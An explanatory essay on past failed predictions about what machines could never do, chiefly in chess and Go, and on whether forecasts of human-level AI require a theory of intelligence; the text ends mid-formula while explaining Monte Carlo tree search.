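# Failed predictions about the limits of AI, and whether forecasts of human-level AI need a theory of intelligence

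## The two arguments and how they meet

Predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) are as old as the field, and some have proved too optimistic and others too pessimistic. As Melanie Mitchell recounts in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the *New York Times* reported in 1958 that the US Navy expected the perceptron, an early learning machine, to lead to a computer that could walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence. Other people declared that machines would never beat the best players at chess or Go, or write decent prose, but machines have since done all three.

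Two arguments about the future draw on this history. According to the track-record argument, claims that AI cannot do something are weak today because similar claims have failed in the past. According to the no-theory argument, forecasts of human-level AI are unfounded without a comprehensive theory of intelligence. Such a theory would explain what intelligence consists of and what produces it, well enough to predict what a given system will be able to do.

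Human-level AI is AI that can do nearly everything a capable person can do with the mind. Many writers call roughly the same thing artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but exact definitions differ in ways that matter a great deal. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define AGI as a system that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They also cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers that used two other targets. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour.

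AI has moved well beyond chess, Go and fluent prose. As of December 2026, the strongest systems work as agents that take a goal from a person, plan the steps and carry them out using software tools. They often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies, and they have solved famous mathematical problems that had been open for decades. But their abilities are uneven. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that models still lose track of information over long tasks, make basic mistakes in logic, and do not automatically learn from each new experience.

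### The track-record argument

With its usually unspoken step included, the argument goes like this:

1. People have said with confidence that machines would never do certain things, such as beat the best players at chess and Go, or write well.
2. Machines have since done those things.
3. Today's claims about what AI can never do resemble the old claims in whatever made the old ones fail.
4. Therefore today's claims deserve little weight.

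The main weakness of the argument from failed predictions is its assumption that current predictions resemble the failed ones. A cautious version of the argument needs very little resemblance. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), the programmer Dan Luu checks the forecasts of a widely cited AI sceptic and concludes that when something is already happening, the people who call it impossible are probably wrong. That rule is hard to dispute, but it covers only what AI already does. Luu's longest worked example is Zitron's claim in November 2024 that Meta was a dying company. Meta's revenue then grew by 22 percent in 2025, which counts against Zitron as a forecaster but has almost no bearing on what machines can do.

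*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) gives the bolder version of the argument. Many abilities that people now take for granted in machines would once have looked impossible, so a sceptic who would have dismissed them is a poor guide to what machines will be able to do next. The survey quotes one such sceptic, who wrote that robots will never do "creative things". Even this version is only about abilities, so someone can accept that AI keeps doing what people said it never would and still ask why economic growth has changed so little.

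An argument of this type relies on a base rate, the share of predictions of a given kind that turned out right or wrong. Suppose someone found fifty old claims that machines would never do some specific task, and machines had since done forty of those tasks. The base rate of failure would be 80 percent, which would give initial reason to doubt a new claim of the same kind.

Forecasters have to choose which past cases count as "of the same kind", though. The chosen group is called the reference class, and the forecast depends on it. The science writer Matt Ridley collects dismissals from outside AI: Ernest Rutherford called talk of nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, and Steve Ballmer of Microsoft said in 2007 that the iPhone had no chance of a significant market share. Compared with these cases, any claim that a technology will never work looks foolish, but inventors have also spent centuries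 failing to build perpetual motion machines. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, treat the conservation of energy as a prediction that no such machine will ever work, and nobody has refuted it. They call reasoning from a group of similar cases "the outside view" and observe that people who use it rarely justify the grouping.

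Another problem with collections of famous blunders is that nobody collects the dull predictions that held up. People also change the wording as they retell the stories. A 2016 review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy traced many early AI predictions to their original sources. It found that there was a peak of hype from 1956 to 1973, but that later writers commonly exaggerate what the best-known predictions of that time implied.

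### The no-theory argument

This one is shorter:

1. Nobody can soundly forecast when AI will reach human level without a theory of intelligence.
2. Nobody has a theory of intelligence.
3. Therefore forecasts of human-level AI are unfounded.

In *Without a theory of intelligence*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2026) gives the fullest recent statement of the argument that predicting AI requires a theory of intelligence. Kelly writes that nobody knows what the smallest thing is that could produce intelligence, whether humans and machines share some ingredient of it, how to measure it, or whether it is one thing or several. He concludes that "if we have no theory, we can never predict what AI will do". He also says that people will have no theory until they can predict what AI will do. Taken literally, these two claims make both the theory and the predictions impossible, because each requires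 the other first. He can't mean them that strictly, because he expects researchers to find the theory by experimenting on AI systems, much as the microscope led to germ theory. Kelly is enthusiastic about AI and is not answering the track-record argument, though other people use his premise to answer it.

*Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, a December 2026 essay by Notes from the Circus, criticizes a narrower target, the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction in *Situational Awareness*. He compared successive language models to a preschooler, an elementary schooler and a smart high schooler, then extended the line to reach AGI by 2027. The essay objects that a ranking doesn't measure amounts. It gives the example of the Mohs scale, which orders minerals by which one scratches which. Topaz, corundum and diamond are neighbours on the scale, but corundum is roughly twice as hard as topaz,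 and diamond is roughly four times as hard as corundum. If intelligence is like that, equal steps on a chart need not be equal amounts of anything, and a straight line through them has no clear meaning.

The objection seriously weakens forecasts that extend a trend line labelled "intelligence", but it matters much less for forecasts about tasks, such as the date by which AI will do a given job as well as the people who now do it. An earlier essay in the same newsletter, *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, concedes that people can evaluate software without solving the philosophy of mind, provided their tests support their claims.

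The two arguments meet over whether sound forecasting needs a theory. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, criticizes the trust people place in scaling laws, the regularities by which models improve as developers add data and computing power. In R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he calls them mere "empirical observations, like Moore's Law", the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, cite Moore's law as a highly successful non-causal model, in which a forecaster extends a trend without understanding what drives it. They add that such models are much harder to test than causal ones, since it is hard to say what would make the trend stop. The comparison with Moore's law therefore does not settle the matter for Marcus, because a forecast can have some support even without a theory.

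### Where they meet

People often use the no-theory argument to answer the track-record argument. They say the old errors concerned single tasks such as chess, which has rules and a result, so everyone could see when a machine had won. Human-level AI is different, they argue, because nobody can say what the full list of tasks would contain. On this view, the failed claims about chess belong to a different reference class from a claim about human-level AI, and so lack the resemblance that the track-record argument needs.

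This argument works well against one inference, from "people were wrong about chess" to "human-level AI is coming soon". It was stronger in 1997, when Deep Blue, an IBM machine that could only play chess, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. A single model can now write essays, write programs and do mathematics. It still can't do everything a capable person can, but machines are no longer limited to single tasks.

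The reply also applies to predictions that AI will never reach human level. If nobody knows what human-level AI would consist of, then nobody knows that machines cannot reach it. A confident "never" needs a theory at least as much as a confident date does, and people who say "never" usually have one, whether or not they call it that. *Top 10 Reasons AI Will Never Become Superintelligence*, an article of October 2026, argues that minds differ in kind from any collection of switches, and that no computer made of switches can grasp a general truth by induction. Right or wrong, that is a claim about what intelligence consists of, so anyone who makes it cannot also object that nobody knows what intelligence consists of.

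The linguist Emily Bender's objection in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has a similar problem if it is turned into a prediction. Bender argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and that the field's founders simply assumed that learning and intelligence are computable. If that assumption is unfounded, forecasters should not rely on it. But it could still be true, and anyone who predicts that AI will never reach human level has to show that it is false. Ridley is more consistent than most in admitting ignorance. After listing failed predictions, he allows that his own optimism about AI could be as wrong as other people's pessimism.

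### Four claims that people run together

"AI can't do that" can mean at least four things, and different evidence bears on each of them.

| Claim | Chess example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| No machine can do it | "No machine will ever beat the world champion." | One machine that does it, at any time |
| This method cannot do it | "Programs of this type will never play master chess." | Success by that method; success by another method leaves the claim standing |
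| It will not happen before a date | "No machine will be champion by 1968." | Success before the date |
| It has not happened yet | "In 1968, no program plays at master level." | A look at the best programs of 1968 |

A never claim is a prediction, with no date attached, that no machine will ever do a stated thing. Deep Blue's victory refuted the one in the table. Never claims have one-sided resolution, meaning that a machine can refute one at any time but its author can never declare it confirmed. A tally of settled never claims will therefore consist mostly of failures, even if the people who made them were sensible.

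A claim that a particular method will fail is easy to mistake for a claim that no machine will ever succeed. The usual example is the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI. According to *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018), Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four areas and put chess and Go in the most complex formal one. He thought work in that area would succeed only once something beyond the existing machines became available, which is a much weaker claim than saying no machine could ever play these games.

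A dated negative prediction, that machines will not do something by a given date, can come true even when the claim that they never will is false. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell forecast that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. According to The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, the strongest programs were still rated well below master level in 1968. A prediction that their forecast would fail would therefore have been correct, even though a computer beat the world champion in 1997.

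A person can reasonably reject "never" and still insist on "not soon". *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) does both. Its title is about as bold as a dated negative prediction gets, yet it opens by warning that showing a technology *won't* happen is harder than it seems. It gives the example of an expert who has walked a forest's paths for decades and found every one blocked by boulders, but still has no guarantee that an open path will never turn up. Sammons (2026), in *No, Artificial General Intelligence is Not Coming*, is less careful. The article's summary says AGI is not happening "any time soon, if ever", and "if ever" turns a vaguely dated prediction into something close to a claim that AGI will never happen. Evidence that today's systems fall short could support the prediction that AGI won't come soon, but it gives very little support to the claim that it never will.

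### What "undermine" could mean

People who say that the lack of a theory of intelligence undermines forecasts of human-level AI could mean that the forecasts are false, that they are unjustified, or that their ranges should be wider. An arrival forecast gives a date by which AI will reach a stated ability, or a probability for each possible date. For example, Tom's Guide reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, predicted in October 2026 that AGI would arrive in 2028 or 2029.

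Ignorance about intelligence cannot show that this forecast is false. A guess with nothing behind it can still come true.

It could show that Hassabis has no good grounds for the forecast, provided that only a theory could supply them. But trends might supply some. Sarma and colleagues find real predictive signal in the growth of computing power and in scaling laws, although they call forecasting as a whole immature.

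The mildest meaning is that Hassabis may have some grounds, but not enough for so narrow a range. His record makes this charge plausible. In December 2025 he said AGI could be five to ten years away, or roughly 2030 to 2035. Ten months later he named two years outside that range. Unless the news in between was extraordinary, at least one of the ranges was too narrow.

Armstrong and colleagues point out that exposing hidden assumptions generally widens a forecast in this way. A forecast might assume, without stating it, that progress will continue at its present pace. Once that assumption is explicit, the forecast no longer rules out futures in which the pace changes, so it is more likely to be true. Exposing assumptions also narrows arguments that AI is impossible. Their example is a proof that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. The proof still allows a program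 to beat every human being in every situation a human being will ever meet, so it doesn't rule out AI, as it first seems to.

If nobody understands intelligence, a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive should be less certain, with more probability on dates both earlier and later than the forecaster first named. Concluding that human-level AI must be a long way off requires separate evidence.

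## Chess: the predictions and what refuted them

In a talk in November 1957, Simon predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition" (quoted in Dreyfus, 1965, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*). He and Newell published the forecast in 1958. The talk also included forecasts about theorems, music and psychology.

Simon had a few grounds for optimism. In 1955 Newell had looked at how a machine might play chess and found the necessary mechanisms "so complicated that it is impossible to predict whether they will work". A year later a group at Los Alamos had a program that played poor but legal chess on a six-by-six board and beat a beginner. In 1957 Alex Bernstein's program for an IBM computer played two passable amateur games on a full board. Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw then wrote their own program.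 Simon believed that chess masters use rules of thumb, called heuristics, to pick the few moves worth considering, and that researchers could discover these rules by having players think aloud. In October 1960 their program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

Simon's arrival forecast was thirty years too early. He was right that a computer would become the best player in the world but wrong about how, because the machine that beat the champion did not win by imitating masters.

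### Dreyfus's report of 1965

Dreyfus's reply came out two years before Simon's deadline. It is famous for the statement that no chess program could play "even amateur chess". This was a claim about what had not happened yet, and it was a fair description of the published programs. Newell, Shaw and Simon had rated the Los Alamos program, Bernstein's program and their own as mediocre.

Dreyfus's argument about the future is separate and starts from how people play. He used the record of a player thinking aloud, who notices that an enemy rook is undefended and then works through the ways of attacking it. Dreyfus called this second step "counting out" and agreed that machines can do it. Newell and his colleagues estimated that a person considers far fewer than 100 positions per move, so the player can hardly have noticed the rook by checking each piece and all its possible defenders in turn.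 Dreyfus concluded that players first "zero in" on a promising part of the board, guided by cues at the edge of their attention, and that this is a different process from counting out.

He then sorted intelligent activities into four areas, according to how far they depend on human abilities of this sort.

| Area | Character of the activity | Games | Programs that suit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Associationistic | Meaning and context don't matter; people learn by repetition | Memory games, such as naming a country that starts with the last letter of the previous one | Decision trees, searches through lists |
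| II. Non-formal | Depends on meaning and context that nobody has spelled out; people learn from examples | Riddles | None |
| III. Simple formal | Meanings are fully explicit; people learn by rule | Nim, checkers | Exact procedures, or a search of limited size |
| IV. Complex formal | Like III in principle, but in practice each part depends on the rest; people learn by rule and practice | Chess, Go | Searches that use heuristics to discard moves |

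Dreyfus expected digital computers to do well in areas I and III, make no progress in area II, and make only a little in area IV. He thought significant progress in II and IV required computers "of an entirely different sort", of which the human brain was the only known example. His claim was about one method and didn't rule out other kinds of machine, but nobody knew how to build them, so in practice it was close to a claim that machines would never make such progress.

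The report's most direct discussion of chess concerns the evaluation function, the part of a game program that scores how good a position is. Suppose a programmer wants this score to reflect which pieces are in danger. The simplest definition is that a piece is in danger if an enemy piece attacks it. That is too crude, because a rook attacked by a queen is usually safe if a pawn defends it. So the programmer adds a rule about defenders. But the capture might also uncover a check or allow a forced mate, and whether a trade is good depends on who is ahead and who is attacking. With each refinement, the definition takes in more of the board. Eventually it becomes circular, because it includes things like the possibility of a forced mate, which the programmer can define only by asking, among other things, which pieces are in danger.

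On this argument, the programmer can keep a crude definition of danger and get crude play, or refine it until the program gets stuck in a loop and cannot play at all. At that point, Dreyfus wrote, the limits of such a program would be "a matter of principle rather than simply of practice". Human players avoid this problem because they make their idea of danger only as precise as the current move requires.

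Dreyfus conceded that a machine could in principle calculate every line of a finite game like chess to the end. He suspected that the limit was near, but wrote that only experiment could show how far faster machines and cleverer programs would get. He also predicted that a player who picked out the interesting moves and left the calculation to a machine would be a formidable opponent. This prediction held up well. In 1998 Kasparov introduced a form of chess in which both players consult computers, and he argued that a person and a machine together were stronger than either alone.

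### Mac Hack and Papert's rebuttal

Dreyfus taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). While his report was circulating, Richard Greenblatt, a programmer there, was writing a better chess program called Mac Hack. It was the first program to play in a human tournament and the first to win a tournament game against a person. It also beat Dreyfus in 1967.

The AI researcher Seymour Papert had arranged that game. Papert (1968) writes in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that a newsletter for AI researchers then reprinted the moves, with Dreyfus's phrase about amateur chess as the only comment. Dreyfus complained that this misrepresented him, because he had stated a fact and made no prediction.

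Dreyfus was right about that sentence, since a loss in 1967 cannot refute a statement about the programs of 1965. But Papert had a good answer. He asked whether Mac Hack counted as a "significant development". If Dreyfus said no because the program played only decent tournament chess, he could not fairly call his opponents deluded, since many of them hoped only for ordinary human competence. If he said yes, his method had put the boundary in the wrong place. He had inferred from several years without progress that the boundary was near, and one new program was enough to undermine that inference. However, the game was not evidence about whether a digital computer could ever be world champion.

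Papert also attacked Dreyfus's table, which put checkers in area III on the ground that a program can explore all possibilities as many as twenty moves deep. Papert calculated that even with only five legal moves per position, a low figure for checkers, and a few millionths of a second per position, a computer searching twenty moves deep would need centuries to play a single game. So good checkers programs could not be winning by complete enumeration either. Chess is much harder than checkers because it has perhaps thirty moves per position rather than perhaps seven, but Dreyfus had treated this difference in quantity as a difference in kind.

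Papert's best point was that, even if the early failures showed that chess was beyond the computers of the 1950s, Dreyfus never considered whether it would also be beyond a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity. Papert complained that Dreyfus's theory had no number between "twenty" and "enormous". That is slightly unfair, given Dreyfus's remark about leaving faster machines to experiment, but he made it in passing and never tried to work out how much faster a machine would need to be.

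### How search got round the argument

The way past the loop was to leave "danger" undefined. A program that does this works in four steps.

1. It generates every legal move from the current position, every reply to each of those, and so on to a fixed depth.
2. At the end of each line it applies a crude evaluation function. It might simply add up the pieces, with 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, and subtract the opponent's total.
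3. It works backwards from these numbers. Where the opponent is to move, it assumes the reply that is worst for itself. Where it is to move, it takes the best.
4. It plays the move with the highest resulting number.

The program has no concept of a defended piece. If the opponent's queen attacks a rook that a pawn defends, the program tries the capture and the pawn's recapture, and calculates that the opponent would give up 9 points for 5, so it predicts no capture. If moving the pawn would expose the king, the recapture is illegal, and the program calculates that the rook is lost. The same search detects discovered checks and forced mates. A programmer who tried to define danger would have to foresee all these cases, but a search finds them by following the rules of the game.

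There is no loop, because each position's number depends only on positions later in the line, and every line ends at the chosen depth. Dreyfus was right that a crude definition gives crude play if the program looks one or two moves ahead, but he overlooked that the same definition gives much better play when the program applies it to positions eight moves ahead.

The obstacle to exhaustive search is the amount of computation it requires. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking eight moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, means examining 35⁸, or about 2.3 trillion, positions. Belle, a chess machine of the early 1980s, examined about 100,000 positions a second and would have needed about 260 days to choose a single move this way.

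A technique called alpha-beta pruning removes most of this work without changing the result. Say the program has fully examined move A and found that it leads to an even position. It turns to move B, and the first reply it tries wins a knight for the opponent. The program can now drop B without looking at the other replies. They can't make B better than A, because the opponent can always choose the reply that wins the knight.

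The saving is greatest when the program tries the best moves first. It then has to consider all the moves of one side but only one good reply by the other, so the number of positions grows by a factor of 35 on every second move instead of every move. For a search eight moves deep, the minimum is 35⁴ + 35⁴ − 1, or about 3 million positions, which Belle could examine in 30 seconds. Real programs examine more than the minimum because the best order can't be known in advance, so programmers put a lot of effort into guessing which moves to try first. Belle still searched about eight moves ahead, and from 1980 it often beat masters.

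The method was already known when Dreyfus wrote. By 1962, students at MIT had built alpha-beta pruning into a chess program at the suggestion of the AI pioneer John McCarthy. But the program lacked speed, taking between five and twenty minutes per move.

Dreyfus was partly right, because a program with a crude evaluation function misses whatever lies beyond its search depth. Strong players learned to exploit this weakness. As late as 2002, the world champion Vladimir Kramnik won two games against Deep Fritz by playing quietly for advantages too far off for its search to find. But each increase in speed let programs search deeper, and the argument about loops gave no reason why that should stop.

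### Levy's bet and the forecasts around it

Chess players were arguing about this before Dreyfus joined in. Winter's *Chess and Computers*, a collection of historical notes, reprints a report of a 1963 Moscow television discussion about whether the world champion in 2000 would be a man or a machine. The grandmaster Yuri Averbakh thought that in about 35 years machines would be able to compete with masters and even grandmasters. His estimate was roughly ten years too late. The former world champion Vasily Smyslov said that a machine could never play better chess than a man, just as a mechanical composer could not rival human imagination. He gave no reason beyond this analogy. In 2004, after going through one of his own best games and finding mistake after mistake, he withdrew the claim, saying, "The computer can outdo anyone now".

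I. A. Horowitz and P. L. Rothenberg made a better prediction in a book of the same year. Winter quotes their opinion that humans would probably hold the championship "for centuries to come", unless someone built "a fantastic superspeed electronic brain". Such a machine eventually won. They were right about what it would take to beat humans, but did not foresee how soon engineers would build it.

The best-known wager on the subject dates from 1968. According to *Computers and Chess*, a history on Chess.com, it began at a workshop on machine intelligence in Edinburgh, where David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, beat McCarthy in a friendly game. McCarthy replied that a program would beat Levy within ten years. They bet on it, other researchers joined McCarthy's side, and the stakes eventually reached £1,250.

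Levy bet that no program would beat him in a chess match by a set date, and he was right. Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* quotes him as saying that until 1977 no program was good enough to make a formal match worthwhile. In 1978, in Toronto, he beat the program Chess 4.7 by 4½ to 1½. The one game he lost was the first that a computer had won against a human master under tournament conditions. Two years earlier, the psychologist and chess master Eliot Hearst had written that a program of the time could win such a game only if the master blundered absurdly, "perhaps in a drunken stupor". Levy had chosen a notoriously dubious opening in the game he lost, but he wrote afterwards that the program was far stronger than he had thought possible when he made the bet.

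In 1973, halfway through the ten-year bet, Levy wrote that he would clearly win, and that he would still win if the bet ran for another ten years. He also speculated that no program would become an International Master, the rank below grandmaster, before the end of the century, and that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. His reason was the "lack of conceptual progress" in more than two decades.

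The ten-year extension would have run to 1988, and Levy would have narrowly survived it. *ComputerChess History* recounts that in December 1989 he played four games in London against Deep Thought, a machine in Pittsburgh, and lost them all. The prediction about International Masters had already failed in substance, since Deep Thought had beaten a grandmaster in a tournament in 1988. The remark about science fiction, which comes close to saying "never", was not refuted until 1997.

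Levy was largely right that programmers did not understand chess much better than before, but he wrongly assumed that programs could not get much better without such understanding. There was no great conceptual breakthrough in computer chess in the 1970s. Dan and Kathe Spracklen, who wrote the successful home program Sargon, attributed 90 percent of the improvement in programs to faster calculation and only 10 percent to better evaluation of positions. Looking one or two moves deeper helped far more than experts had expected.

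Douglas Hofstadter's prediction about chess failed, and so did the reasoning behind it. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he speculated that no program that only played chess would be able to beat everyone. A program that good would have general intelligence, and it might well reply to an invitation to play that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. The prediction ruled out one method, the specialised chess program, on the idea that chess at the highest level draws on the whole of a person's mind. That may be true of people, but Deep Blue could not hold a conversation. In 1996, after the machine had won its first game against Kasparov, Hofstadter conceded to the *New York Times* that a player could bypass deep thinking in chess, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

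People who built chess programs were as divided as people who played against them over when a program would become world champion. The magazine *Softline* collected predictions on the last evening of a North American computer chess championship. Monroe Newborn, a programmer and tournament organiser, thought a program could be world champion within five years. The International Master Michael Valvo said ten years, and the Spracklens said fifteen. Ken Thompson, who co-created Belle, thought a program that could "beat all comers" was more than twenty years away. A few people expected that no program would ever do it. The most common guess was around the year 2000.

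Later accounts often place this poll at the 1982 championship, but the participants must have been talking at the twelfth championship, in 1981. The article appeared in January 1982, and the Computer History Museum's *Peter Jennings' papers* include material on that year's championship, the thirteenth, dated November. Fifteen years from late 1981 is late 1996, so the Spracklens missed Deep Blue's victory by about six months. Newborn was off by more than ten years. The people who said "never" were wrong, and the article gives no reasons for their view. Thompson's answer, a dated negative prediction, is harder to score. A computer had beaten the champion in one match by 1997, but programs were still only drawing matches with the best players in 2002 and 2003. If "beat all comers" means winning reliably, he was about right.

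### Kasparov, Deep Thought and Deep Blue

Garry Kasparov, who became world champion in 1985, made two predictions that people often confuse. In Paris in 1988, someone asked him whether a computer would beat a grandmaster in a tournament before 2000. He said there was no way, and offered his advice to any grandmaster who had trouble with computers. His prediction failed within the year, when Deep Thought beat the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen.

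A team of graduate students led by Feng-hsiung Hsu had built Deep Thought at Carnegie Mellon University. According to The Spectator (1989), it examined 700,000 positions a second and looked about ten moves deep in most variations, while Hsu's rivals preferred a more "human" approach that considered fewer moves and judged them more carefully. Deep Thought's reported speed and depth fit well with alpha-beta pruning. With ideal move ordering, a search ten moves deep examines about 105 million positions, which takes two and a half minutes at that speed, roughly what a tournament player spends on a move. Without pruning, the same search would take more than a century. Nigel Short, then the world's third strongest player, told the magazine that he should perhaps look for a second career.

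In a 1989 interview with a French games magazine, which Winter translates, the interviewer brought up Larsen's defeat and asked Kasparov whether a computer would one day be world champion. "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" Kasparov answered. He said that no program would ever surpass human intelligence, in which he included intuition and imagination, and asked whether anyone could picture a machine writing a novel or poetry, or conducting the interview.

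After a dated prediction had failed, Kasparov moved to one without a date. Later that year he beat Deep Thought easily in both games of a match, which showed that machines were not yet good enough. But his argument in the interview was about all machines at all times. It assumed that beating the world champion requires human intuition and imagination, and that a machine with those could also write novels. Deep Blue beat him without being able to do any of the other things on his list. His conclusion failed because winning at chess did not require the abilities he thought it did, regardless of what machines would later manage in literature.

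Some observers reasoned better than Kasparov. Bob Meadley, an Australian reader who wrote to Winter about the interview, hoped Kasparov was right but said that a computer would prove him wrong if it looked at 700,000 positions a second and quickly discarded most of them. The machine that had beaten Larsen was already running at that speed. Winter thought the outcome would depend on whether programmers could teach computers long-term planning, or whether computers would become so good at calculating that their lack of planning no longer mattered. A newspaper column of February 1989, *‘Deep Thought’ in chess*, observed that every chess writer who had said "never" had discovered that "never is a very, very long time", but also that the programmers' forecasts had been wildly optimistic.

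IBM hired Hsu and two of his colleagues to build a successor. They first hoped to have a thousand chess processors ready for Kasparov by 1992, but were years late. When Deep Blue played him in February 1996, Levy said he would stake his life on Kasparov being able to win all six games if he wanted to. Kasparov won the match 4 to 2 but lost the first game, so Levy had been badly overconfident about the margin.

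Deep Blue won the rematch by 3½ to 2½ on 11 May 1997, a date that Hoekenga's *Mind over Machine* treats as a landmark well beyond chess. It could examine 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. Searching 36 billion positions would cover six moves in full without pruning, and twelve with ideal pruning. Schaeffer's *A Gamut of Games* (2001) attributes the success of game programs to a better understanding of the problems and to new algorithms as well as to hardware. Deep Blue's evaluation function was also more elaborate than a count of the pieces, but its builders improved it one feature at a time and let the search make up for its faults. Dreyfus had presented a choice between crude play and an endless loop, which left out this combination.

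One narrow win in a six-game match refutes the claim that a machine will never beat the champion, but it does not show that machines are reliably better. IBM never gave Kasparov a rematch. One win was enough for Newborn, who calls Kasparov's defeat "the end of the experiment" in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Monty Newborn* (2013). Other matches followed. Kasparov drew with two commercial programs in 2003, and in late 2006 Deep Fritz, running on an ordinary desktop computer, beat Kramnik 4–2. Nobody has staged a major match of this kind since.

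## Go: the predictions and what refuted them

After Deep Blue's victory, people who thought chess was too narrow a test of intelligence pointed to Go, a Chinese board game more than 2,500 years old. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. The stones never move, but a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

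### Why the chess method failed

Both parts of the chess method, deep search and a crude evaluation function, run into trouble in Go.

Go has far more moves to search than chess. The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) gave an average of about 200 legal moves per position, compared with 35 in chess. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), who worked on game programs, wrote that the number can exceed 250. At 250, looking four moves ahead means searching 3.9 billion positions, compared with 1.5 million in chess. The newspaper calculated that a machine as fast as Deep Blue, even with pruning, would need a year and a half to look 14 moves ahead in Go.

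Schaeffer and colleagues considered evaluation the bigger problem. A chess program can start by counting pieces, but all Go stones are alike, and a stone is worth something only if its group survives. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, can't be captured, because the opponent would have to fill both and the rules forbid filling either one first. In the middle of a game, many groups don't have two eyes yet, so a program scoring the position has to work out which of them could still make two against the opponent's best play.

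Hsu, who had helped build Deep Blue, estimated in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007) that working out whether one group of stones will survive can take a search of a thousand to a million positions. More than ten such groups may be on the board at once, and the survival of one can depend on its neighbours. This is close to the loop Dreyfus described for chess, but a Go program can't avoid it by counting pieces.

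### Forecasts from 1965 to 2007

In *The Mystery of Go* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that getting a computer to play Go reasonably would require somebody to formalise the principles of good strategy "or to design a learning programme". He gave no date and didn't say "never", but he expected the task to be even harder than for chess, because experienced Go players often can't explain why one move is better than another. Both predictions held up well. Machines beat the best Go players 19 years after they beat the chess champion, and they did it by learning.

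The best-known forecast came two months after Deep Blue's win, when Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and keen Go player, told The New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". His evidence was that a reasonably intelligent person could learn the game and beat every existing program within a few months. This showed how weak the programs of 1997 were, but not how fast they would improve.

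In the same article David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest programs, called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless for Go". His claim was about only one method, and it has held up much better than Hut's forecast, since no brute-force program has ever beaten a top professional. Fotland wanted to make a program "play smart like a person" instead. His own program recognised about 1,100 patterns of stones, used some 200 strategic ideas such as attacking weak groups, and considered only five or ten moves per turn. Programs of this kind improved for a while and then got stuck at amateur level. Bouzy and Cazenave concluded in a survey of computer Go that standard AI methods were useful but could not produce a strong program, and that the game needed new methods.

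Some people roughly foresaw the new method. ChessBase's *Forget chess* (2002) reprints a newspaper article in which a Go programmer says that a strong program will have to learn from its own mistakes, and that no one yet knows how to do that. Another programmer, Reiss, had an idea for a program that learned by analysing professional games, but he dropped it because it was too much work. He expected Go to remain a "juicy problem" for many decades. The site's editors disagreed and thought number-crunching would probably win, as it had in chess.

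Hsu agreed, and in 2007 he predicted that a machine would reach world-champion strength within ten years. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's greatest players, eight and a half years later. But Hsu had expected brute-force search to succeed. He calculated that newer pruning techniques could keep the search tree for Go from growing faster than the one for chess, that stored results would reduce the computation needed to judge groups, and that a machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue would then be fast enough. He doubted that random sampling, which was becoming popular, would play a significant role. Because he was right about the date but wrong about the method, his success is weak evidence for his way of forecasting.

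It is hard to find a named expert who said that machines would *never* win at Go. Hsu mentions critics who, after Deep Blue, predicted that no program would ever challenge the best players, but he doesn't name them. Kevin Kelly, in The Technium (2008), attributes the same belief to "some Go fans". Hut and Reiss predicted long waits instead. Counting Go as a failed prediction of "never" therefore requires checking whether the people cited said "never" or "not for a very long time".

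### Monte Carlo tree search

The first big advance came from giving up on evaluation. In 1993 Bernd Brügmann had a program judge Go positions by playing random games from them. The idea became powerful in 2006, when, as Chess Programming Wiki recounts, Rémi Coulom combined it with a search tree and named the result Monte Carlo tree search. The program repeats four steps until its time runs out:

1. It starts at the current position and follows promising moves down the tree to a position at the edge.
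2. From there it plays random legal moves for both sides until the game is over.
3. It records who won and updates the win rate of every position along the path.
4. It adds a new position to the tree.

The program does not need a prediction of which groups will survive, because the survivors are still on the board at the end of a random game and it can count the score. In an example from Schaeffer and colleagues, 73 percent of random games end in a win after move A, compared with 54 percent after move B. The program ranks A higher without any explanation of why A is better.

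The search also has to decide which moves deserve more random games. In 2006 Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári proposed a rule that treats moves like slot machines. A sensible gambler mostly plays the machine that has paid best so far, but sometimes tries the others in case they have only been unlucky. The rule picks the move with the highest value of

w/n + c√(ln N / n)

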